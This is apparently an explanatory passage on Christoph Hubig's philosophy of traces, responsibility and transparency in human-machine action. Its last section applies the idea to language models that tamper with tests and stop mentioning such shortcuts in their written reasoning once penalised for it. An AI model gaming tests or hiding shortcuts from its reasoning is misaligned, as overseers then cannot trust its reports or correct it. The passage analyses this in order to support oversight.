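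Hubig also sees a loss of traces in how people and machines work together. When two people deal with each other, each forms expectations about what the other expects, and they correct these by talking. A robot forms patterns from people's tracked behaviour, but its users cannot check what its developers expected of them. Hubig therefore prefers the term "coaction" to "interaction". People can also exploit such systems. If self-driving cars in an unavoidable collision steer towards the better-protected vehicle to injure fewer people, drivers have a reason to buy badly protected ones.

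When such a collision happens, nobody can simply divide the responsibility among people, machines and circumstances, because each has already shaped the others. Hubig calls for "responsibility networks", in which the people concerned negotiate who delegates what and who is liable. He also discusses legal shortcuts, such as the European Parliament's 2017 proposal of an "electronic person" with a fund for paying damages. But he thinks society remains responsible for social upheaval, and that people should stop assigning that responsibility to "digitalisation".

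Hubig's demand for transparency has also become more specific. In *Kartierung der Problemfelder und ethischer Kompass* ("Mapping the Problem Areas and an Ethical Compass"), a reply to Armin Grunwald also from 2019, he calls it naive to demand transparent algorithms, because nobody can provide them for machines that learn. He asks for openness about the sensors and therefore the inputs, the choice of learning strategies, and the structure of the system as a whole. He thus places more of the burden on the people who build systems than he did in 2007, when he wanted the systems to account for themselves.

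In his reply to Grunwald, Hubig also describes a case where traces are plentiful but misleading. If police software marks certain people or places as dangerous, officers check them more often, find more offences and so confirm the profile. He sees a similar loop in filter bubbles, where people enjoy the absence of irritation and take it as confirmation.

### An application: a language model's written reasoning

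The concept can also be applied to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, though none of these texts discusses them and the application is not Hubig's. Developers who want to stop such a model from taking shortcuts, like tampering with the tests its code is meant to pass, might penalise it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model may then take fewer shortcuts, or it may take just as many and stop mentioning them.

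Such reasoning is an output, generated just as the answer is, but it can also be a trace of how the model arrived at that answer. A footprint is likewise a product of walking, and a detective can estimate a walker's weight from it because its depth depends on the weight and few people try to disguise their footprints. By this standard, the reasoning is a fairly good trace of shortcuts as long as the model mentions most of them. Under the penalty, it becomes a worse trace because the text depends more on what the training punishes, and the model can avoid punishment by taking a shortcut without mentioning it.

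To count the shortcuts a model takes but doesn't mention in its reasoning, someone would have to compare that reasoning with what the model did, much as people in Hubig's account compare a result with what they intended. A mismatch would be a trace from which the developers could infer something about the training.

The case shows a gap in the rule on page 171, which lists preserving traces and producing them together. In 2007 Hubig wanted systems to provide an account, which would be a produced trace. Such an account is useful only if training does not reward the system for making it look good and people can check it against the system's behaviour. The case also supports Hubig's later demand for openness about how people build and train these systems, because anyone who saw only the reasoning would think the penalty had worked.
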